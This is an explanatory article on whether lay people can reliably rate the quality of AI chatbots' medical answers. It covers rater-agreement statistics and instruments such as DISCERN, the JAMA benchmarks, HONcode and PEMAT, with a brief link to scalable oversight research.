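# Can lay people reliably rate the quality of AI medical answers?

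## What does it mean for a lay person to rate a medical answer reliably?

A lay evaluator is a person without clinical training who rates health information, such as a patient, a member of the public, or someone paid to score text. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to help lay people tell good health information from bad, first in leaflets and on websites, and more recently in AI chatbots' answers to medical questions.

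Clinicians can check only a small fraction of AI medical answers. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. If each person asked one question a week and a clinician spent one minute checking each answer, the work would take five million hours a week, or 125,000 clinicians working full time. A careful check takes longer than a minute. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, needed 262 physicians to write scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that over 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions. At one conversation per person, ChatGPT would have 5,000 health conversations in about eleven seconds.

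Lay ratings are cheap by comparison, and people already rely on lay judgement, whether or not it is any good. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Of these users, 69% felt confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, though the poll did not test whether they could. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* describes an earlier KFF poll, in which about 42% of people who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional who could have checked it.

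Developers rely on lay judgement too. They train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which doesn't require those people to know any medicine. Some also use lay raters in formal tests. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), lay users rated 80% of answers from Med-PaLM, an early medical language model from Google, as helpful, compared with 91% of answers written by clinicians.

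### The qualities of an answer

In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks what he can take for a sore knee. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, explains in plain words that it reduces pain and swelling, suggests taking it with food, and wishes him a quick recovery. The explanation is correct and the advice about food is ordinary, but the reply omits that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

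He would probably rate this answer highly, and he would be right in several respects. "Quality" covers at least six different things here, and a reader who has only the text can judge some of them much better than others.

| Quality | The question it raises | Can a lay reader judge it from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the medical statements correct by the best available evidence? | Only where the text contradicts itself or something the reader already knows |
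| Completeness | Does the answer include what the reader needs to know, including risks and alternatives? | Only with a list of what ought to be there |
| Safety | How likely and how severe is harm if someone acts on the answer? | Mostly not, though anyone can see whether it carries a warning |
| Clarity | Can the intended reader understand it? | Yes |
| Usefulness | Does it address the question and help the person decide what to do? | In part: the reader can judge the fit to the question, but not whether the advice will work |
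| Empathy | Does it respond to the person's worry or distress? | Yes |

Lay readers are better judges of clarity than medical experts are. If a cardiologist finds a paragraph about heart failure easy to follow, that is little evidence that her patients will.

Completeness is harder to judge than it seems, because nothing in an answer shows that a warning is missing. The ibuprofen answer, for example, gives no hint that it leaves out the risk of bleeding. Readers do care about completeness. In *What Is Health Information Quality?*, a University of Brighton survey with 329 responses, people ranked descriptions of symptoms, treatments and side effects among the most important features of a health website. The same paper notes that a page could include all of these and still misinform. For example, someone selling a useless remedy can describe the disease, the remedy and its side effects at length.

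Rating an answer's safety requires medical knowledge and a prediction of what could happen if someone relies on it. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical AI, has raters estimate the extent and likelihood of harm to a user who relies on the answer, on a scale from no foreseeable harm to possible death. Safety can also differ from accuracy. A wrong date for the discovery of insulin hurts nobody, while the ibuprofen answer could put a man in hospital without saying anything false about ibuprofen.

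People mistake usefulness for accuracy more easily than any other quality, although the public does seem to distinguish the two somewhat. Pew Research Center found that 47% of Americans who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% call it somewhat helpful. In a separate Pew poll, covered by Healthcare Dive, only 18% of users called it very or extremely accurate. The comparison is rough because the questions came from different surveys, but it suggests that a high helpfulness score is weak evidence that the rater thinks an answer is accurate, and even weaker evidence that it is accurate.

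Some designers of medical AI tests have divided the work this way. *AfriMed-QA* (2024), a test built around African health questions, had non-clinicians rate whether answers were relevant, helpful and locally appropriate, and had clinicians rate correctness, omissions and potential for harm. The human evaluation in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which covers Med-PaLM 2, used six lay raters alongside physicians. One of its questions was which of two answers better reflected the "current consensus of the scientific and clinical community", which a person who does not know the consensus can only guess from tone.

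Most published evaluations leave lay people out. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated AI output on health. Only nine mixed clinicians with non-clinicians such as patients or students. Fifty-six studies measured accuracy in some form, while only 12 measured potential for harm. Empathy is not among the six main qualities the review identified.

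### Agreement and validity

In the study of measurement, "reliable" has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. Ratings are reliable if they come out the same when someone else does the rating, or when the same person rates again. The usual test is inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different raters score the same text. Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure, which here is mainly accuracy. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, like the readings from a bathroom scale that shows four kilos too much every morning.

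Raters can agree and all be wrong. If ten people who have never heard of the interaction rated the ibuprofen answer, they might well give it nearly identical high scores. They would agree because they all like clear prose and none of them would know about the problem. Something like this happened in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), where ten lay people rated three chatbots about equally well, while five physicians gave them clearly different ratings.

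Disagreement between raters limits how valid their ratings can be. If two people must call each answer good or bad, and they differ on 20 answers out of 100, one of them is wrong each time they differ. Together they have made at least 20 mistakes in 200 ratings, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Low agreement therefore proves that a rating method has a problem, while high agreement is much weaker evidence that the method works.

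To measure validity, researchers compare the ratings with a reference standard, usually a clinical guideline or the judgment of a panel of clinicians. A guideline is explicit and anyone can look it up, but it goes out of date and doesn't cover many of the things people ask chatbots. A panel can consider any question, but its members may disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians split on 22.5% of the cases they graded. Nearly all of those cases had two graders, so by the arithmetic above, at least roughly one grade in ten was wrong, assuming each case had a correct grade. Knowing that a machine wrote the answer may sway clinicians as well.

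When clinicians' ratings are the reference standard, errors in those ratings make lay people look less reliable than they are. A lay evaluator who was always right would still disagree with a clinician whenever the clinician was wrong. Lay-clinician agreement should be compared with how well clinicians agree with one another, and readers need both figures.

### Correlation, kappa and the intraclass correlation

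Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. It does not measure whether one set is higher than the other. Suppose a clinician scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 out of 5, and a lay evaluator scores the same answers 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, even though the lay evaluator gave full marks to an answer the clinician thought middling and rated none of the answers poor.

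The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts on which two raters match. That percentage flatters raters when most of the texts are good, because two people who say "good" nearly every time will match often without reading a word. Kappa corrects for this. Two raters each judge 100 answers:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: good** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
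| **Rater A: bad** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They match on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, which sounds excellent. But if each had said "good" to a random 90% of the answers, both would have said "good" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for 82% agreement by luck. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

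The table shows why the figure is so modest. At least one rater objected to 15 of the answers, but both objected to only five. If each rater had called 50 answers good and 50 bad, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, because chance agreement would have been 50%. High chance agreement also lowers kappa in real data. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort scoring criteria into types, the models agreed 80% of the time, but chance agreement was 65%, so kappa was 0.43. If both raters call every answer good, chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined and the ratings give no evidence that the raters can tell answers apart.

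Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally. That is reasonable for good-or-bad verdicts, but on a five-point scale it ignores that 1 against 5 is a much larger disagreement than 4 against 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. In a common version, the penalty is the square of the gap, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Weighted kappa also drops when one rater scores higher overall than the other, a difference that correlation misses. For the three answers above, correlation was 1, but this version of weighted kappa is 0.25.

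The intraclass correlation (ICC) serves a similar purpose and works easily with more than two raters. Scores vary because some texts are better than others, some raters are stricter, and people are inconsistent. The ICC is the share of that variation that comes from the texts, so it is near 1 when scores depend mostly on the text and near 0 when they depend mostly on the rater and chance. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which the ICC among clinicians rating AI output was 0.43.

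Some versions of the ICC ignore consistent differences in strictness, as correlation does, while others count them as disagreement. Studies also differ in whether they report the ICC for a single rater or for the average of a panel, which is always higher if the raters agree at all. The standard formula for a panel of k raters is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), so a single-rater ICC of 0.43 becomes about 0.79 for the average of five. Averaging cancels out individual raters' quirks but not a mistake they all share. The ten readers of the ibuprofen answer would have a very high panel ICC, despite their shared mistake, if they were equally consistent about everything else.

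### Catching the bad answers

For many purposes, a lay evaluator mainly needs to notice dangerous answers. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the evaluator flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that the evaluator does not flag. A study should report both, because flagging every answer gives 100% sensitivity and flagging none gives 100% specificity.

The chance that a flag is right also depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong or unsafe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe. An evaluator with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 35 of the unsafe answers and 190 of the 950 safe ones, so only about 16% of her 225 flags are right. If 300 of the answers were unsafe, 60% of her flags would be right. So as chatbots improve and bad answers become rarer, a lay evaluator's flags become less informative even if her skill stays the same. The percentage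 of answers she rates correctly doesn't show this problem, since at the 5% base rate someone who approves every answer scores 95% without catching any unsafe ones.

This is a case of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of how to supervise AI on tasks that the supervisors could not judge well unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets this beside a 2016 definition that emphasizes making good use of scarce human oversight. Medicine fits both definitions, and Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra: could a group of non-clinicians get a language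 model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book? Clinicians would be involved only at the end, to mark the result.

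## What do DISCERN and similar instruments ask the reader to check?

In the late 1990s, a team based at the University of Oxford worked on an earlier version of Cotra's question about non-clinicians and medical advice. They wanted patients to be able to judge a medical leaflet without medical training or another source to consult. The team produced DISCERN, an instrument (a fixed set of questions with a scoring scale) for rating written information about treatments. Researchers have since applied DISCERN to websites, videos and chatbots' answers.

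### How the developers built DISCERN

*The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) describes how DISCERN was developed. The British Library and the research programme of the UK's National Health Service paid for the work. The team recruited a panel of fifteen people, including three hospital specialists, two general practitioners, three representatives of self-help groups, a health journalist, a medical publisher and one "health consumer". The panel read a random sample of patient information on heart attacks, endometriosis (in which tissue like the womb's lining grows outside the womb) and chronic fatigue syndrome. The strength of the evidence about treatment differed between the three conditions.

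The panel drew up criteria from this reading, and the team turned them into a draft. The panel then tried the draft on new material about the same conditions. The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, held a debate and rewrote the questions. In the final test, 15 people who provided health information for organisations and 13 members of self-help groups rated leaflets from 19 national self-help organisations. The self-help members, who were closest to ordinary patients, agreed with one another less than the providers did.

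These raters also answered eight questions about DISCERN's "face and content validity", meaning roughly whether its questions looked sensible and covered the right topics. Their answers were favourable, and the developers' published account, *DISCERN* (1999), calls the instrument "reliable and valid". Face and content validity are weaker than the sort of validity that matters most here, because people can find questions sensible whether or not the scores follow accuracy. None of the steps Charnock lists compares the scores with the accuracy of the leaflets.

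### The sixteen questions

The questions fall into three sections. Questions 1 to 8 cover whether a reader can trust the publication, questions 9 to 15 cover its information about treatment, and question 16 is an overall rating. "Treatment" includes self-care, and "treatment choices" include having no treatment.

| Question | What earns the full 5 points |
|---|---|
| 1. Are the aims clear? | The opening states what the text covers and whom it is for (a descriptive title is not enough) |
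| 2. Does it achieve its aims? | Everything promised in the aims is there |
| 3. Is it relevant? | The information suits the reader's own life and circumstances |
| 4. Are the sources clear? | Main claims carry a reference that the reader can trace to a full entry at the end |
| 5. Are the dates clear? | All the acknowledged sources have dates |
| 6. Is it balanced and unbiased? | The text as a whole is fair and draws on more than one source |
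| 7. Does it list further sources of support and information? | Full details of at least one, not counting local branches of the same organisation |
| 8. Does it refer to uncertainty? | A clear mention of any uncertainty about treatment |
| 9. Does it describe how each treatment works? | An explanation for every treatment in the text |
| 10. Does it describe the benefits? | At least one benefit for every treatment in the text |
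| 11. Does it describe the risks? | At least one risk for every treatment in the text |
| 12. Does it describe what happens without treatment? | A clear account of at least one risk or benefit |
| 13. Does it describe effects on quality of life? | A clear reference to daily life for any of the treatments |
| 14. Is it clear that there may be other treatments? | The text makes this very clear, even if it describes only one |
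| 15. Does it support shared decisions? | Specific matters to raise with a doctor or family |
| 16. Overall quality | A score of 4 or 5 on most of the questions above |

Some DISCERN questions ask for a personal judgement. Charnock illustrates Question 3 with the example of an unmarried, self-employed woman who is about to have gynaecological surgery. Her factsheet assumes all readers are married housewives who will go back to "domestic duties", so she should give it a 1. A married housewife could rightly give the same factsheet a 5. Two raters can therefore disagree on this question without either being wrong.

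Question 6 covers faults that a lay reader can see. In another of the handbook's invented examples, a doctor writes a leaflet about a treatment for a skin condition, and a national self-help organisation distributes it. The leaflet's only evidence comes from the scientist who sells the treatment and one patient with a "miraculous" cure, and it dismisses every alternative as unacceptable. A reader can give this leaflet a 1 without knowing any dermatology. The handbook also tells raters to ignore what they know about the author, because respected doctors and charities can produce poor information.

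Questions 9 to 15 are about completeness, but they are easy to satisfy. Questions 10 and 11 require only one benefit and one risk per treatment, however minor. Raters can't tell whether a list of risks is complete without consulting another source, and the developers did not want them to need one. The ibuprofen answer to the man on warfarin mentions no risks, so it would score 1 on Question 11. If the chatbot had added only that ibuprofen can upset the stomach, the answer would score 5 despite omitting the risk of bleeding.

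The University of Oxford has barely changed the questions in *DISCERN* for the web. In the current version, the hint for Question 4 also lists links to online sources as a way to check where the information came from.

### Scores, totals and bands

Raters score each question from 1, a definite no, to 5, a definite yes. The scores 2, 3 and 4 all mean "partially", and raters largely decide for themselves how serious a shortcoming has to be to lower a score from 4 to 2. Each question comes with hints about what to look for. Most are only a guide, but a few work as rules. For instance, a text that has references in the main part but no list at the end can't score 5 on Question 4.

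Raters have guidelines, but no formula, for scoring Question 16. They should give a 5 if most of the earlier scores were 4 or above, a 1 if most were 2 or below, and a 3 if high and low scores roughly balance. Charnock calls the answer an "intuitive summary" and encourages users to "trust your own opinion!"

The handbook contains no instruction to add up the scores, but later researchers have done so in two ways. Some add the scores for the first 15 questions, for a total between 15 and 75. Others include Question 16, for a total between 16 and 80, as in *The quality and reliability of patient education regarding sound therapy videos*. The second method partly counts the same judgements twice, since Question 16 summarises the other 15. A score of 60 means something slightly different under each method, so a reader needs to know which one a study used.

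Researchers also attached labels to the totals. *Is the Quality of Toothache-Related Information Published in Brazilian Websites Adequate* used a common set for the 15-question total:

- very poor: 15–26
- poor: 27–38
- fair: 39–50
- good: 51–62
- excellent: 63–75

These bands divide the range into five nearly equal parts, and "good" is not tied to any level of accuracy or safety. The cutoffs also vary slightly between studies. A total of 27 is "poor" on this list but "very poor" in *Review of the Quality and Reliability of Online Arabic Content*, which rated 29 web pages about diabetic eye disease.

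Totals can also change for reasons that have little to do with medicine. If a text states no aims, it scores 1 on Question 1 and the rater skips Question 2. Suppose a leaflet earns 45 points on the other thirteen questions. If it states clear aims and fulfils them, it gets 10 more points, and its total of 55 is rated "good". If the publisher deletes the paragraph that states the aims, the total falls to 46, which is rated "fair". Printing the wrong dose of a drug would not lower the total, because no question covers whether the dose is right.

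### Checking for the causes of inaccuracy

Charnock, one of DISCERN's developers, writes that good information "will be accurate" but that the instrument cannot assess accuracy, "as this would require checking against other sources". For the same reason, raters can't use it to establish whether the information is up to date, or whether the text covers every benefit, risk and area of uncertainty. According to the guidance on Question 4, a high score means that the sources are explicit, not that the information is correct.

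The University of Oxford's current web page, *DISCERN*, gives the same warning near a statement that people can use DISCERN "without the need for specialist knowledge" or other publications. The warning is necessary because DISCERN is offered to lay readers, who can seldom judge accuracy from the text alone.

The developers got around this by having readers check for common causes of inaccuracy. Information may be wrong because it is old, so Question 5 covers dates. A writer may be promoting one treatment, so Question 6 covers balance and Question 14 covers alternatives. Readers need to know where a claim came from to verify it, so Question 4 covers sources. Question 7 covers further sources, which let readers fill in what the text left out.

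Checking a text for warning signs is reasonable, just as a food inspector who can't test every meal for bacteria can still check the temperature of the fridge. But it only works if the warning signs and the errors tend to occur together in the texts people actually read, which later researchers had to test. Publishers can also easily remove the warning signs without correcting any claims, for example by adding a reference list or a new date. And a careful, impartial writer who misreads a recent trial, but cites it properly and mentions the alternatives, will still score highly despite the false statement.

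A question can't do much to separate accurate texts from inaccurate ones if nearly all of them get the same answer. Charnock used this argument when she ruled that the author's name does not count as a source, since nearly every publication gives one. The same problem can also affect Questions 4 and 5. Charnock expected few publications to do well on them, because references were uncommon in patient leaflets at the time, and references are still uncommon in some places. In *Quality and reliability of clear aligner information on Brazilian orthodontists’ websites*, a 2026 study of 113 sites, 93.8% got the lowest rating for stating their sources and 80.5% got the lowest for dates.

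Some researchers who use DISCERN have not heeded the warning. For example, *Large language models and child mortality* presents DISCERN under the heading "Reliability and accuracy".

### Other instruments

DISCERN mixes questions about content with questions about publishing criteria, such as a named author, a date, cited sources or a disclosure of funding. Anyone can check the publishing criteria without medical knowledge. Other instruments mix the two kinds of question differently, and several were not meant for patients to use.

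The JAMA benchmarks consist of nothing but publishing criteria. They come from an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* by Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio (1997), *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet*, with a subtitle that warns the reader and viewer to beware. There are four:

- **Authorship:** the names of the authors, with their affiliations and credentials.
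- **Attribution:** references and sources for the content.
- **Disclosure:** who owns the site, who pays for it, and any conflicts of interest.
- **Currency:** the dates on which someone posted and updated the content.

Researchers usually give one point for each benchmark. Klila, Chatton and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of Web-based information on obsessive compulsive disorder*, split the benchmarks into nine smaller items. Either way, a page that recommends a dangerous treatment can get full marks if it has a named author, a reference list, a funding statement and a date. *Evaluating the readability, quality and reliability of online patient education materials* nevertheless counts three points out of four as "highly reliable" and says the benchmarks measure accuracy.

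The HONcode let readers look for a seal instead of checking a website themselves. Health On the Net, a foundation in Geneva, awarded the seal to websites that met eight principles. *The HONcode in brief* lists these as the authors' qualifications, support for the patient's relationship with a doctor, privacy, sources and dates, evidence for claims, clear presentation with contact details, funding, and advertising. The fifth principle relates most closely to the medical content, because it requires "appropriate, balanced evidence" for any claim about a treatment's benefits.

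Boyer, Gaudinat and colleagues, several of whom ran or helped to found the organisation, explain in *Accessing Reliable Health Information on the Web* (2017) what the seal certified. Website owners applied voluntarily, and from 2014 they paid between 50 and 325 euros. Trained reviewers spent an average of 80 minutes on each site. They checked how its owners produced and maintained it, but did not evaluate "the veracity of the site's content". Boyer and colleagues still conclude that people "can trust" certified sites, citing research that found more reliable information on them than on randomly chosen sites.

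Health On the Net also asked untrained volunteers from the public to assess sites against the eight principles, which are largely publishing criteria. The attempt failed. Boyer and colleagues concluded that the full task was too large and complex for a crowd, although people might manage yes-or-no tasks, such as confirming that software had found the right date on a page. The seal has since been discontinued. Cherian (2023), in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'*, quoted a notice on the foundation's website that gave 15 December 2022 as the closing date.

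Other researchers shortened DISCERN in *Brief DISCERN, six questions for the evaluation of evidence-based content* (2009). They pooled six earlier studies of 388 mental health websites and used factor analysis, which groups questions whose scores tend to rise and fall together. They kept two questions about sources and four about treatment. Totals run from 6 to 30, and a score of 16 or more is meant to show a lay person that a site's content is good. In the original data, only 36% of the good sites scored that high, though few of the other sites did. A site can also pass without naming any sources, since 5 points on each treatment question and 1 on each source question add up to 22.

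In the University of Oxford's *Instructions*, DISCERN's developers require users to apply it as a whole and to leave out a question only when it does not suit the topic. Researchers still use shortened versions. *The quality and reliability of short videos about Marfan syndrome* used mDISCERN, which has five yes-or-no items and omits the questions about how treatments work and their benefits and risks.

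LIDA is for people who build health websites. In the current version, Minervation's *The LIDA Instrument* (2023), they score each feature from 0 ("never") to 3 ("always"). The main score allows up to 63 points for accessibility, 54 for usability and 27 for reliability, so reliability makes up less than a fifth of it. The reliability questions cover updates, funding and how the owners produce their content. A question about whether the content agrees with current best practice is in an optional supplement, and Minervation warns that answering the supplement may mean contacting the site's owners. The question next to it, "Is the content accurate?", is about spelling mistakes, wrong references and misfiled information.

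PEMAT, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, measures whether people can understand a text and whether they can tell what to do after reading it, which DISCERN's developers deliberately left out. *An Instrument To Assess the Understandability and Actionability*, by Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach, lists items that include everyday language, informative headings, and at least one clear action for the reader. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) commissioned PEMAT for professionals who choose materials for patients. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* states that the tool "does not assess accuracy or comprehensiveness". The ibuprofen answer would do well on many of the items because it uses plain words and tells the man exactly what to take.

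| Instrument | Made for | Items | What it covers in the content | Publishing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Patients, information providers, authors | 16, scored 1–5 | Aims, relevance, balance, uncertainty, treatment details | Sources, dates, further reading |
| JAMA benchmarks | Readers of medical websites | 4, usually scored 0 or 1 | Nothing | All four items |
| HONcode | Website owners seeking a seal | 8 principles | Evidence for claims, clear presentation | Most of the rest, including authors, sources, funding and advertising |
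| Brief DISCERN | Patients and the public | 6, scored 1–5 | Four questions about treatment | Two questions about sources |
| LIDA | Website developers | Scored 0–3 | Level of detail; best practice only in the supplement | Ownership, funding, updates, references |
| PEMAT | Health professionals and librarians | 24 for print, 17 for video | Wording, organisation, clear actions | None |

*What Is Health Information Quality?* counted about 1,100 citations of the JAMA benchmarks and 600 of DISCERN in the scientific literature, but found no data on how many people had used either when looking for health information. Unprompted, people may not care much about publishing criteria. When the survey's respondents ranked 27 features of health websites, the only JAMA criterion in the top half was whether a site cites its sources, which came eleventh. In an earlier study that the paper cites, Eysenbach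 and Köhler watched people search for health information and saw none of them look for who was behind a site.

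## Do lay raters using an instrument agree with one another?

In DISCERN's final test, the raters most like ordinary patients agreed only slightly better than chance. Information providers and self-help group members gave each leaflet an overall score (Question 16), and the University of Oxford team calculated weighted kappa for each group. The team also reported a figure for the expert panel.

| Group | Weighted kappa, overall rating | 95% confidence interval |
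|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.59 |
| Information providers | 0.40 | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| Self-help group members | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.27 |

A kappa of 0.23 means that the self-help members' disagreement was 77% of what it would have been if each member had kept the same mix of scores but assigned them to the leaflets at random. The panel's figure was 47%. Both figures give more weight to larger gaps between scores.

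The providers are a better comparison for patients than the panel, because they rated leaflets from the same sample as the self-help members. The panel's 0.53 is not a fair benchmark because the panel had written the criteria and rated different material.

Agreement also varied from question to question, in a similar pattern in every group. The Oxford team attributed this to the personal judgement that some questions require. *The Readability and Quality of Web-Based Patient Information on Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma*, a later study, gives figures for single questions, though not for lay raters in particular. Its two raters scored 57 sets of web information about a cancer of the upper throat. Of these questions, they agreed most on whether the text describes effects on quality of life (kappa 0.87) and least on whether its aims are clear (0.21). They agreed well on all four JAMA benchmarks, with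 kappas from 0.71 for the date to 0.93 for authorship.

### Is DISCERN reliable for patients?

The Oxford team concluded that DISCERN is reliable and that "experienced users and providers" can use it to tell good publications from bad ones. The figures give some support to the claim about experienced users and providers. Charnock's handbook and the university's current DISCERN page both make a broader claim, that the guidelines can be "consistently understood and applied by a wide range of users". A kappa of 0.23 among self-help members does not support that broader claim.

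The team still expected patients to benefit from DISCERN, and to use it better with training. That is plausible, but the groups in the test differed in professional knowledge as well as in experience with the instrument, so the test can't show how much of the gap training would close.

Raters with professional knowledge don't always agree more, either. *Translating and Adapting the DISCERN Instrument Into a Simplified Chinese Version* compares kappas from four translations. Health educators or experts used the Japanese, German and Chinese versions, and their kappas were between 0.53 and 0.59. The kappa for the Brazilian Portuguese version was 0.85, and the paper suggests that better-qualified raters may agree less. The evidence for this is weak, because the four studies also differed in language and in the texts rated.

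### Three consumers who agreed well

Griffiths and Christensen (2005), in *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, found much higher agreement. They asked three people with a history of depression, but no professional experience in mental health or research, to rate 24 depression websites with DISCERN. Their total scores correlated at 0.78, 0.77 and 0.68 for the three pairs of raters. The scores of two health professionals who rated the same sites correlated at 0.86.

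The Oxford figure of 0.23 is for one question, while Griffiths and Christensen's 0.78 is for the total of 15, so the two are not directly comparable. A rater who is too generous about risks and too harsh about sources can still reach a sensible total because the errors partly cancel. Recent studies show the same effect. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, two raters had an ICC of 0.62 on a single global score and 0.88 on a modified DISCERN. Adding up questions probably explains only part of the gap, though. The consumers' totals correlated at 0.91 with their answers to Question 16, so if the remaining differences were random, their answers to that question alone would still have correlated with one another at roughly 0.6.

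Correlation is also a more lenient measure than kappa. In *Evaluating Written Patient Information for Eczema in German*, the raters' DISCERN scores correlated at 0.88, but their average kappa was 0.59.

Griffiths and Christensen employed the three consumers as casual research assistants and gave each the handbook. Each applied DISCERN 24 times, and few patients will ever use it that often. Three people also form only three pairs, compared with 78 among the 13 self-help members, so a few like-minded recruits could have produced the result. The sample of 24 websites was small too. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.68 runs from about 0.38 to 0.85.

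The choice of websites probably helped as well. Griffiths and Christensen wanted a wide range, so they drew three sites at random from each level of Google PageRank (a score based on how many pages link to a site, and how important those pages are) from 0 to 7. The Oxford leaflets all came from major national organisations and were probably more alike. It is easier to agree on which of two texts is better when one is much better. If single-rater reliability is 0.23 and the texts' quality then becomes twice as spread out, with the raters no more careful than before, reliability rises to 0.54:

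(4 × 0.23) / (4 × 0.23 + 0.77) ≈ 0.54

The 4 is there because doubling the spread quadruples the variance.

One comparison in the study does favour the instrument, because the consumers agreed more with one another when they had DISCERN's questions and hints than when they rated their satisfaction with the same sites. They rated satisfaction by answering nine yes-or-no questions, including whether each site was useful, trustworthy and attractive, and their totals correlated at only 0.60, 0.58 and 0.26. Some of the difference may reflect taste, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a website is attractive.

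### Later studies

Later papers often report good agreement, but many of the raters are experts, whose agreement is not evidence that patients would agree. For example, in *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials*, three experts scored leaflets written by chatbots, and their DISCERN totals had an ICC of 0.87.

*Development and analysis of quality assessment tools* (Josfeld and Huebner, 2023) reports agreement between lay people using instruments for rating cancer information. The researchers' group in Jena, Germany, had built these instruments partly from DISCERN and the HONcode. Two lay people used the instrument for websites to rate 50 sites about thyroid cancer, and two used it to rate sites about diet for cancer patients. Agreement was measured with Kendall's W, which shows how similarly raters rank the texts on a scale from 0 to 1. The lay pairs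 scored 0.74 and 0.76.

Those figures make the agreement look stronger than it is, because with two raters W is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between their rankings. Two people who rank websites at random will therefore score about 0.5, and Josfeld and Huebner call agreement above 0.5 "acceptable". Converted to correlations, the lay pairs' results are 0.48 and 0.51, well below those of the three Australian consumers.

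The lay raters also agreed with each other more than with the other raters. The other two raters of the thyroid sites were a patient and a physician, and W for all four was 0.52. Calculated from the published figures, the average correlation between a lay rater and one of the other raters was about 0.30 for the thyroid sites and about 0.21 for the diet sites, where the other raters were medical students. So some of the agreement between lay raters came from a shared lay point of view. The only patient in these studies agreed with the physician more than with the two lay raters, perhaps from having learned a lot about the disease.

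Raters can agree very closely if the questions are simple enough. In *A Tool That Assesses the Evidence, Transparency, and Usability*, Dobbins, Watson and colleagues (2018) present an instrument they wrote for a Canadian website about healthy ageing, with only yes-or-no questions. The raters were trained staff who had a degree or were about to finish one. In 2014, they tried ten questions on 120 web resources, and the single-rater ICC for whether a page named its author or editor was 0.47. The team then reworded questions, dropped one about scrolling and added four about research evidence. A year later, on 107 other resources, the ICC was 0.94 for the authorship question and 0.988 for the total score. Both rounds used trained raters, so the improvement probably came more from clearer wording than from training.

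Like DISCERN's developers, Dobbins and colleagues left accuracy out of their instrument because lay raters could not check it. Raters instead judge things such as whether a page draws on randomised trials or systematic reviews. Dobbins and colleagues present this as a proxy for the quality of the claims, and say that whether it works still needs to be tested.

Most website ratings of the period had no reliability figures. Gagliardi and Jadad (2002), in *Examination of instruments used to rate quality of health information*, looked at awards and seals of approval displayed on health websites. Their 1998 review had found 47 rating systems, none of which reported how well raters agreed. Of the 51 more they found in the update, 11 belonged to organisations whose websites had gone, 35 did not reveal their criteria, and five gave no evidence of reliability or validity. None of the 98 systems appeared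 to have been validated. DISCERN's developers did measure agreement among patients and reported that it was low.

Many instruments are also unsuitable for lay people. *What Do Evaluation Instruments Tell Us About the Quality of Complementary Medicine* (Breckons, Jones and colleagues, 2008) found 39 instruments that disclosed their criteria. Only 12, including DISCERN, consisted of closed, objective questions that someone with no knowledge of the subject could answer from the website alone. According to Dobbins and colleagues, researchers had tested the reliability of just two of the 12.

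### How many lay raters would be enough?

The standard formula for a panel's reliability, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, comes from the way independent errors cancel. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the rest of the variation in scores, 1 − ρ, is error. Averaging k raters leaves the part that comes from the texts alone and divides the variance of the error by k, so the reliability of the average is

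R = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Rearranging gives the number of raters needed for a chosen R:

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

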